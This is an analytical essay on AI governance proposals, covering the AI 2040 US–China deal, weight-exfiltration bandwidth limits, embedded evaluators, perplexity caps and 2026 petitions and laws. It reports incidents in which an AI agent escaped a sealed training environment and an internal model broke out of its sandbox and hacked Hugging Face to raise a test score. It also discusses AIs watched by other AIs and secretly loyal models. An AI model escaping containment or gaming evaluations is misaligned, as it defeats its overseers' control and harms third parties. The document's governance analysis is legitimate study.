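Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling AI under a shared capability ceiling. From the early 2030s the two governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers then use millions or billions of these AIs to work on alignment, at sites the AIs cannot easily leave, while other AIs watch them. If alignment is harder than expected, the pause can continue indefinitely.

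The most unusual part of the deal is *total research transparency*. Companies publish nearly everything about how they develop AI, including their code and experiments, but withhold the weights, much of the training data and a few other details. Anybody can buy computing time at a research site and work with the newest models on the same terms as company staff. The rule covers research, but customers' conversations with finished AIs stay private in principle.

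The team expects publication to weaken the race between companies. A company gains little from a risky new training method if all its competitors see it immediately. Academics and rivals can check a company's argument that its model is safe, so regulators don't have to rely on the company's own experts. It is also much harder to make an AI secretly loyal to a chief executive or a president when outsiders can follow every step of its training.

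Publication also helps cheaters. The team very roughly estimates that 67% of new algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with 14% if researchers had to work and stay inside sealed sites. Kokotajlo and his co-writers accepted this because they feared bad regulation more than secret projects.

To protect the weights, the research sites can send out only about one megabyte of data per second. Users bid for a share of this, and everything sent goes into a public archive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and could get out in under two weeks. Alexander wrote that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades, but that is true only of enormous models, since the limit allows about 32 terabytes a year. The sites would therefore also need the public archive, where other people could notice the theft.

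The last part of the deal is *mutually assured compute destruction*. Each country can destroy the other's data centers but must expect to lose its own in return. This resembles MAIM, except that the two governments negotiate the threat and arrange their data centers to make it credible. The choice of sites is likely to be unpopular. One critic quoted by thezvi could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in their country.

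The threat should discourage either side from breaking the deal, and it limits the damage if one does. Companies would keep adding chips throughout the 2030s, so if the deal then collapsed, governments could race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they had when they signed it, and AI would improve faster than if they had never made a deal. Kokotajlo therefore wants both sides to lose the data centers built since the signing, which would return them to roughly where they started.

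### The hidden 1.5%

If the governments find 98.5% of the chips, a determined cheater could keep the other 1.5%. One branch of the scenario follows a secret project with computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 0.25% of the world's computing power at the start of 2029, which is equivalent to about 200 million H100s. The two percentages are consistent if the cheater is a country with about 33 million H100s, a sixth of the world total, because 500,000 is about 1.5% of 33 million.

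Under the deal in *AI 2040*, a cheater could still use these chips to train a very powerful and dangerous model in secret. At the speed implied by MIRI's figures, 500,000 H100s would pass the main training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 35 minutes. In 100 days they could perform around 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 4,000 times that limit.

The team relies instead on the secret project being slow to improve on that model. Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train the final system, and about half of the world's 200 million H100s are doing AI research in early 2029, 200 times as many as the secret project has. How much that slows the project depends on how closely the speed of research follows computing power, which nobody knows. As a rough illustration, if the world's open projects, racing at full speed, could have reached superintelligence in one year, the secret project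 would need the following time.

| If the speed of research rises in proportion to | Time for the secret project |
|---|---|
| Computing power | 200 years |
| The square root of computing power | 14 years |
| The cube root of computing power | 6 years |

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project used a more detailed model to estimate that a breakout would take somewhat more than ten years. The table shows why this number deserves some caution, since a modest change in one uncertain assumption turns a comfortable margin into a dangerously short one. Leaked research would speed up a breakout, while difficulty replacing worn-out chips would slow it down.

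The Consortium, the group of countries that regulates AI in the scenario, tries to limit what leaks by having companies improve their AIs mainly through larger training runs, because a secret project can copy a better algorithm but not a hundred million chips.

This leaves the possibility of a completely new method that needs few chips. Readers of the AI Futures Project's launch post considered this the plan's biggest weakness, because total transparency would tell everyone about the method. One of them proposed letting only vetted researchers see advanced AI knowledge, as governments do with nuclear weapons research. A member of the team was open to this if there were political will, but pointed out that it would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. A second reader noted that if American and Chinese officials were the only people who knew about such a method, both governments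 could use it in secret.

The team estimated a less than 10% chance that a secret project would stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concluded that nobody would find it worth trying. A reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog answered that China would not have to win, because signing the deal would slow the United States and China would lose little by also running a secret project. This is a good objection, since the team expects China to sign for much the same reason, to stop the United States from pulling ahead.

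The deal is more likely to break down for political reasons than because a secret project overtakes everyone. Friedman reported the team's estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Alexander pointed to New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine, and to the short life of the nuclear deal with Iran. He also expected the deal to fall apart if it dragged on for fifty years without progress. The team therefore wants to finish most of the work within a decade or two, and to keep raising the capability ceiling, partly to give everyone a reason to stay in the deal.

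### Who settles a dispute

The United States and China lead the Consortium, but AI 2040 does not give it a voting rule. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can see whether it does. Countries outside the leading group follow the same rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and some of the wealth, but they have little formal say.

In a scene from 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in *continual learning*, which would let an AI pick up new skills while it works. Regulators approve an AI after studying it, and their approval could become worthless if the AI keeps learning. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American ones want to ban it. The disagreement reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and eventually Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. In general,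 the Consortium bans training practices considered unsafe by "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)".

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he imagined something like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than two countries signing a treaty and then going home. The Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project at the time, so rivals can cooperate closely without much trust. But the two allies were fighting the same enemy, and it is far from clear that American and Chinese leaders would see AI as a common enemy.

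Karnofsky wanted a neutral agency to monitor projects and judge which ones were dangerous. *AI 2040* gives the monitoring to the rival country's auditors and to anyone who reads the published research. This may well work better than a neutral agency, because a rival has a strong incentive to look for cheating, whereas an international body may avoid offending a powerful member. The rival's auditors may also exaggerate what they find, but outsiders can check their claims because much of the evidence is public.

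No one takes over the IAIA's other job of judging which projects are dangerous. In the 2031 dispute, the Chinese and American regulators disagree about the same evidence, and no one has the authority to decide who is right. The IAEA's Board and ISIA's Executive Council could settle such a question by majority vote. Under the Consortium's approach, the leader who bargains better wins, which could just as easily favor the more stubborn side as the safer one.

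Around 2040, once the two governments are convinced that their AIs are aligned, they hand over what Alexander called the "sovereignty layer" of government to them. Human leaders still make policy, but AIs control the nuclear weapons and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. These AIs are the first neutral judge in the plan, so the two leaders have none for the decade before that.

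### Objections to the deal

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a reply to the AI Futures Project, mainly objected that the deal lacked a decision procedure. It argued that countries sign agreements partly to keep raw power from settling everything, and that the World Trade Organization's dispute system exists for this reason. It said leaders would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing what happens before either side presses the button.

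The reply also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles, and both sides know this, but there is no equivalent sign that an intelligence explosion has started. The warning would come from experts who often disagree. A country might also destroy everyone's chips for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, China might do so if its economy depended on AI much less than America's did.

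The team answered that it had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. It thought that even a loosely structured deal, with public research and a mutual threat, would be better than a race in which neither country can see what the other is doing. This seems right, but it does not solve the problem of getting leaders to sign. Leaders might find it easier to accept a procedure they both somewhat disliked than an open-ended threat.

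**Surveillance.** Most AI would run in monitored data centers, and the plan bans new advanced models with public weights, which people could otherwise run on their own machines. It reserves some capacity for AI services that keep no records of what customers ask. According to the same critic, the plan would allow these services up to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, compared with 100 million for services that keep some records and 100 billion for those that may keep everything. About one millionth of the total would be fully private. Ramez Naam, another critic, thought the plan's restrictions violated the spirit of the constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches.

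The team replied that the alternatives would be worse, because a few companies and governments would control AI with much less public scrutiny. It also said the plan would work without the ban on public weights and with much more private capacity. If so, the plan should probably have omitted the ban and allowed that capacity from the start. A reader added that two governments powerful enough to run the deal could also agree to drop its privacy rules. A member of the team conceded this was possible, but thought several democracies sharing power were less dangerous than a single dictator.

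In the scenario, China signs because it is losing the race. Critics were less sure that China would be losing, or would think it was. They put America's lead at perhaps eight months and noted that China is ahead in many other areas, including batteries, electricity production and industrial robots. The team accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it had caught up, but argued that America would then have more. The deal is therefore easiest to reach while both sides are uncertain about who will win. thezvi also reported that China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that made America's lead permanent.

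Chinese leaders might also have different interests from China's. The deal could make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of the leaders who have to sign it. The reply was that losing a race to superintelligence would threaten those leaders even more, because they could lose power altogether or be killed.

Tom Davidson of Forethought worried that if a deal held back AI research while companies kept building data centers, the accumulated compute would fuel a later explosion in AI progress. AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction to address this, but it works only if each side would destroy the stockpile quickly and completely. A government that planned to cheat might first move some chips out of reach. If the stockpile had grown a hundredfold, even a few percent of it would be more than the government had at the start.

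Some readers therefore preferred to limit the chips themselves. One variant would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict computing power, which its proposer thought might gain 15 to 30 years. Another reader suggested that governments destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and estimated that rebuilding them and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, giving diplomats time to repair a broken agreement. A member of the team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. However, a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if everyone else had given theirs up.

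The reader who wanted to dismantle the factories also doubted that officials could control algorithms. In the reader's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a paper on making its AI smoother to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. American academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter, but the responsible US agency has only 200 staff, who are busy with complaints about biased European AIs and a floating data center that harms fish. By the time the agency starts talking to India, American and European companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it.

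The reader thought that rules of this kind could slow algorithmic progress by no more than half, and that chips were easier to control because they are physical objects. Kokotajlo and his co-writers hoped, in part, that AI tools would help officials forecast the results of their decisions. Such tools may help with the analysis, but the officials in the example mostly lack time and the willingness to quarrel with an ally. Romeo Dean, another co-writer, conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation, not on transparency alone, which makes the weakness of regulators more serious.

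People who do not expect superintelligence soon object that the deal would have drawbacks but no benefits. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote that he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would lean toward the AI Futures Project if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. Since he was sure of neither, he suggested that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both more willing to slow down. thezvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep such a promise, because people have already ignored several supposed red lines.

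### Regulating at home first

On an episode of the Lawfare podcast recorded on 3 August, Kokotajlo said he possibly regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until America and China make a deal. In the scenario, Congress passes only an AI Transparency Act and some other small reforms before the deal. He now thought serious American regulation should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal with China more likely.

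This reverses the usual argument in Washington that America can't restrain its companies until China does the same. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argued that Chinese companies make progress largely by building on American work, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. America could adopt good rules and then invite China to match them. His argument is strongest while China is some way behind. As Chinese companies caught up, they would have less American work to copy and could pass the American companies that had slowed down.

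The change also made the advice more practical. A president can't sign Plan A alone, but Congress or a federal agency could begin much of the team's list of smaller measures:

- limit how much of its computing power a company may use for research, for example by requiring 80% for serving customers;
- track chips, and either enforce export controls properly or repeal them;
- protect whistleblowers in AI companies;
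- hire more AI experts into government;
- reduce the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI they sell.

The first measure would have the largest direct effect on an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, about half of AI computing power goes to research in early 2029, so a 20% limit would cut research computing by about 60%. Regulators would have to stop companies from disguising research as work for customers, which could be difficult when a company's most valuable customers include other AI developers. But regulators could use subpoenas and audits, and wouldn't have to negotiate inspections with a foreign government.

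On 5 August Lifland and four colleagues published *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project described as tentative proposals for domestic regulation. On 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management.

The move toward domestic policy makes it more important that *AI 2040* omits the option of a government takeover of the AI companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that no candidate in the 2028 election proposes one, although voters dislike the companies and the government has legal powers it could use. The reader also doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. The forecasters at the 2025 workshop took government-led projects seriously, so the omission is hard to justify.

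Domestic rules would help a company like Magma with only part of the deployment problem. If they limited every American company's research in the same way, Magma could slow down without losing ground to a careless American competitor. But it would still have to worry about foreign competitors, and would depend on its government to know how close they were.

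## How the recommendations changed, and what exists in 2026

In 2022 Karnofsky mostly advised careful AI companies and people who might help build a neutral agency, while later planners mostly advised governments. The table compares the later advice, simplified because the planners disagreed with one another, with what exists in early December 2026. Several existing arrangements look more like Karnofsky's ideas than the later planners' ideas.

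| Question | Advice in 2022 | Later advice | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act? | Careful companies and an agency, then governments | Governments, above all the United States and China | Companies, which ask governments to do more |
| Seek a regulator now? | Not yet | Yes | US state laws on disclosure, with audits to follow |
| Who monitors? | A neutral body | A country's own officials, or its rival's auditors | Outside evaluators invited in by two companies |
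| What should developers share? | Safety findings, selectively | Nearly all their research, or much less of it | Some figures that companies choose to publish |
| Who should be ahead? | Careful developers | Nobody, or a coalition of democracies | Close competition, with proposals for shared limits |
| Who enforces the rules? | A respected agency, with states behind it | States, using inspections and threats | US states can fine companies |
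| How to prevent a seizure of power? | Mostly left aside | Shared votes, logs and published research | Whistleblower protection and competition |

### Who should act

Karnofsky gave companies the longest list of things to do. Governments would step in later to copy the standards that worked and to use force if persuasion failed. From 2024 most planners put governments first, for several reasons. Aschenbrenner thought companies couldn't keep their secrets from China. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would soon catch up. By 2025 Karnofsky himself no longer believed that most developers were racing against their will, which gives less reason to hope for voluntary restraint.

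The companies now ask for government help too. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

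OpenAI once made a promise closer in spirit to the 2022 recommendations. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the pledge in OpenAI's Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Lifland and Siegmann similarly argue that a careful company should sometimes stand aside. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help, and a company in a race will rarely decide that a rival is.

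On 3 September 2026 the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on every frontier developer to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Five weeks earlier, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the US government for help with the same problem. Both requests are reasonable, because state legislators can't negotiate with China and companies say they can't slow down alone, but each side can wait for the other to act first.

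OpenAI did pause on its own for a time. In September, after one of its AI agents escaped a sealed training environment, it halted training and testing of its strongest models, as Constantin reported. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argued that careful companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. Magma faced the same choice in Karnofsky's nearcast. The pause is some evidence that a leading company will wait when its own system alarms it, but little evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

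### Whether to ask for a regulator

In 2022 Karnofsky thought it too early to push for an actual regulator, and in 2023 he generally advised companies against trying to get governments to pay more attention to AI. He feared that officials would write bad rules and keep them. Since then, MIRI has drafted a treaty for governments to adopt as soon as they can, and Kokotajlo has come to favor serious American regulation even before a deal with China.

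The later planners mostly expected to have less time, and they had something definite to regulate. In 2022, warnings about AI systems escaping their developers' control were still forecasts. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score on a test. Karnofsky's worry about rules that outlive their usefulness still applies. The difficulty of choosing a measure for limits on AI, discussed below, is a good example.

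So far, American rules mainly require disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has required developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Karnofsky expected roughly this sequence, with companies writing standards voluntarily and governments then making some of them compulsory.

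Several people want much stronger rules. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested an agency modeled on the US aviation regulator that could test frontier models and block dangerous releases. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a body that reviews models before launch. Congressman Ted Lieu has proposed a bill for an AI "kill switch". The Trump administration had argued that international governance would weaken the United States in its competition with China, though its position may be softening as models start to find and exploit real security vulnerabilities.

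### Who watches the companies

Karnofsky wanted a neutral agency that knew the state of every major AI project. Later planners often gave this monitoring to people with a stake in the race. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed audit teams inside a national project, and Kokotajlo and his co-writers would let each superpower inspect the other. One reason is that a rival has more motive than a neutral inspector to inspect thoroughly. MIRI still proposed an international agency, but it can't exist until governments sign a treaty.

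The nearest thing to a voluntary IAIA is METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, so that METR could assess whether AI agents working inside the company might be misaligned. Access to internal models matters because a dangerous system may do harm long before anyone sells it. Britain's AI Safety Institute has no such access in the scenario *AI 2027*. The companies approved what METR disclosed about their private information. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

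On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who get staff-like access inside a company. Apollo Research is known for testing whether AI systems deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire build tools for studying what happens inside models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Those rights look somewhat broader than those Anthropic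 has over METR. A delay could matter a good deal when companies release new models every few months.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR can only report what it finds, and it works there at Anthropic's invitation. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its assessments, but companies supply access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies to let it back in, so it has some reason to keep them happy.

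METR works inside two leading rivals at once, which neither company's own staff could do. Lifland and Siegmann argued in 2022 that somebody should compare competing systems without favoring either. METR may be able to do some of this, if confidentiality rules let it use what it learns at one company to judge another. It has much less access elsewhere. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Such tests show what a released model can do but very little about what its developer is building next, and a voluntary IAIA would have had the same problem.

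Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first to do so. Companies can't refuse these audits, which avoids METR's main weakness. But annual audits could miss a great deal if AI improves as fast as it does in *AI 2027*.

Federal agencies may eventually do more. An executive order and a national security memorandum gave some of them work on AI in 2026, and the government already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test AI systems. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the Center would get a new director, and its headline criticized official testing. Even an excellent federal tester would mainly reassure Americans, because Chinese officials would have no more reason to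 trust it than American officials would have to trust a Chinese tester.

### What developers should publish

In 2022 Karnofsky wanted companies to share safety methods widely, give some findings only to cautious developers and keep the most dangerous information secret. Later, Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the laboratories and MIRI wanted to restrict much research outright, while Kokotajlo and his co-writers wanted companies to publish nearly everything except the model weights.

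Most of this disagreement comes from different fears. People who mainly fear theft want secrecy, while people who mainly fear what a few insiders might do want publication. Karnofsky's compromise tries to address both fears, but it requires somebody to decide who counts as cautious.

In practice, companies have begun to publish measurements of their progress while keeping most of their methods private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Regulators would need the last figure if they adopted the AI Futures Project's suggestion to limit the share of computing power that goes to research. Anthropic wanted outside evaluators to monitor such figures, which would make them much more useful, since a company is otherwise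 reporting on itself.

OpenAI published a long-run record of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Mowshowitz quoted Pachocki's argument in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) and agreed that the field needed better ways to track progress. He also quoted Kokotajlo, who thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. Anthropic published its own record in early December. Karnofsky had feared that publicity about new abilities would bring reckless developers into the race. That is still a risk, though by late 2026 every serious developer has probably already noticed these abilities.

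### From keeping a lead to agreeing on a limit

In Karnofsky's most hopeful scenarios, careful developers were in the lead. Aschenbrenner also relied on a lead, but wanted a coalition of democracies to hold it. Other plans don't rely on anyone having a lead. MIRI's treaty would stop anyone from using one to build superintelligence, and in *AI 2040* the two superpowers enforce parity by raising the limit on both countries' AI at the same rate.

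One reason the recommendations changed is that leads had come to look short, and OpenBrain's lead is only two months. Another is that the older plan gives every developer that thinks it is careful a reason to hurry.

The companies moved toward the idea of a shared limit during 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day and, according to the software developer Simon Willison, 1,324 by early August. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to slow AI development together, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

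Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed the petition, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies' involvement makes the petition weaker evidence of independent concern among employees, but better evidence that their employers might cooperate with a deal.

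Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* relays a rough count of who had signed by the evening of the first day. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

So about 4% of the three companies' staff had signed. Many people who agree with a petition never sign it, and a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed. But Google's chief executive did not sign, and on the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accused rival AI companies of spreading doom.

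The Next Web collected three objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the chief executives who signed could simply stop. Other critics suspected the big companies of trying to keep smaller competitors out. The signatories had partly answered Sinofsky by writing that competition made each company and country unwilling to slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Karnofsky had rejected in 2025 as a description of AI developers. A petition can't show whether he was right, because it is easy to say that one would slow down if everyone else did.

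Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too soft. He objected that security measures and oversight, two things the signatories wanted time for, would be futile once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, was more hopeful about the politics and thought a deal could begin with just the United States and China. Kokotajlo was encouraged enough to raise his estimates of how wisely people would handle AI.

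**A limit on perplexity.** By October people were discussing a more specific idea, a limit on how smart a model may be. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that such limits were a main topic at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. In November Pachocki suggested a way to measure such a limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, described his suggestion as a proposal for the whole industry.

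Pachocki's proposal uses a measure called *perplexity*. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. The average over many pieces is the pretraining loss, *L*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Each company would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until its methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached an agreed milestone.

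On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made this company policy, at least as an aim. Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

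Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a company that published its scores and promised a limit would be easier to embarrass if it broke the promise. But the proposal leaves out the checking, which was the main purpose of Karnofsky's IAIA.

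Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considered loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

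Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, uses rewards to teach a model to solve problems and behave like an assistant. Kaplan's last objection is serious because much of the danger in Karnofsky's nearcast came from this kind of training, and a limit that covered only pretraining might push companies to do more of it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among models with public weights, he found that ability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best public models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year's worth of improvement would take about two years (1.3 to 2.9 across the interval). Ivanov thought it far from certain that the result would transfer, and companies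 working under a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

Perplexity still has an advantage over the computing limits in MIRI's treaty, because counting chips doesn't reveal how efficiently they are used. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought perplexity a better guide than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency. But inspectors can count chips from outside a company, while only the developer can measure the perplexity of a model nobody else has seen. Embedded assessors might solve this problem at the companies that admit them.

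*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, had proposed a plan in 2023 that did not need a single score. A developer would pause certain work whenever its model failed a test for dangerous abilities, and would notify other developers, who would pause related work. They would all resume once they had adequate safety measures. In one version, a single auditor tests every company's models, which is close to what the IAIA would do. Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as an important obstacle, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised the same problem when he signed the 2026 petition. A government could remove it by legally permitting companies to coordinate, which would be a smaller step than a treaty.

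**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill in Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason ran an article objecting, in its title, that the "superintelligence" ban would criminalize AI that people already use. In November Casar named a narrower priority for the next Congress, a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that builds better AI.

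That narrower ban overlaps with the companies' position. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and the petition was about the same danger. The two sides disagree about how much oversight would be enough, and a threshold would be difficult to write into law because AI already does much of the research at leading companies.

### What happens to a company that refuses

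Karnofsky's agency would mostly have relied on respect, with force as a last resort. Later planners gave force a much more routine role. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted rivals to threaten sabotage, MIRI's treaty would allow attacks on illegal projects, and *AI 2040* relies on each superpower being able to destroy the other's data centers. These planners had concluded that a government or company expecting a decisive advantage would not be deterred by a bad report.

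Existing penalties are tiny in comparison. A first violation of New York's RAISE Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered. The fine would matter little to a company that thought a secret might be worth billions, though its executives might care about the publicity, and a public record of violations could influence later lawmakers.

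The embedded assessors can publish their findings, which puts some pressure on companies because employees, customers and officials may react badly to a damning report. But in *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain releases a model despite outside evaluators' warning about bioweapons. Whether real companies would behave better will remain uncertain until an assessor strongly objects to something a company badly wants to do. An agency with the power to halt a release, like the one Amodei suggested, would make the outcome depend less on the company's willingness to act on such objections.

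### Guarding against the people in charge

In 2022 Karnofsky assumed for most of his analysis that Magma and the IAIA were good actors, and left the danger of people misusing obedient AI until Phase 3. Later writers raised that danger much earlier. Once governments became the main actors, officials who controlled the leading AI became a threat too, and *AI 2027* showed how an Oversight Committee meant to restrain a chief executive could end up ruling the world. Writers proposed more remedies in response. Lifland wanted companies to log and monitor every query their leaders make, Forethought proposed dividing control of the weights among several governments, and *AI 2040* relied on publication.

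The existing arrangements mostly address misbehavior by AI itself. METR's pilot concerned misaligned agents, and Anthropic's oversight figures cover what its AI agents do, not what its executives do with them. These measures could still help against misuse by people, because an evaluator who can read a model's reasoning has some chance of noticing that it is secretly loyal to someone. California's whistleblower protection also helps if an insider knows about the misuse.

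Altman and Brockman gave the more familiar answer that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. There is a good deal of truth in this, but it fits poorly with their wish for the leading companies to agree on limits. An agreement that keeps its members at the same level preserves competition among them but may make it harder for new companies to join them. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the petition, thought that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress. He wanted to start with much more public information about frontier training and the use of AI inside companies, since voters need it to make that decision.

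### What stayed the same

The change from an agency to governments was partly a change of emphasis. Karnofsky already expected governments to use force against dangerous projects if everything else failed. Three months after he invented the IAIA, his *Racing through a minefield* had governments lead the monitoring. Nearly everyone since has agreed that somebody must track AI projects and that companies must protect their weights from theft. MAIM is a partial exception on security, because it works better when rivals can spy on one another.

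The advice to researchers has hardly changed either. In 2022 Karnofsky called for global monitoring, better tests and trusted experts, and almost four years later the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much the same groundwork. The most progress has been on trusted experts, some of whom now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Tests have improved, but nobody can yet confirm that a very capable model is aligned. There are detailed designs for global monitoring but no working system.

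Companies still make the argument from inaction risk much as Karnofsky did, saying that stopping alone would leave the future to less careful developers. OpenAI's September pause shows that a company can set this argument aside when its own model alarms it enough. But a company in that position still has no reliable way to learn whether its rivals, particularly those in other countries, are having the same trouble.
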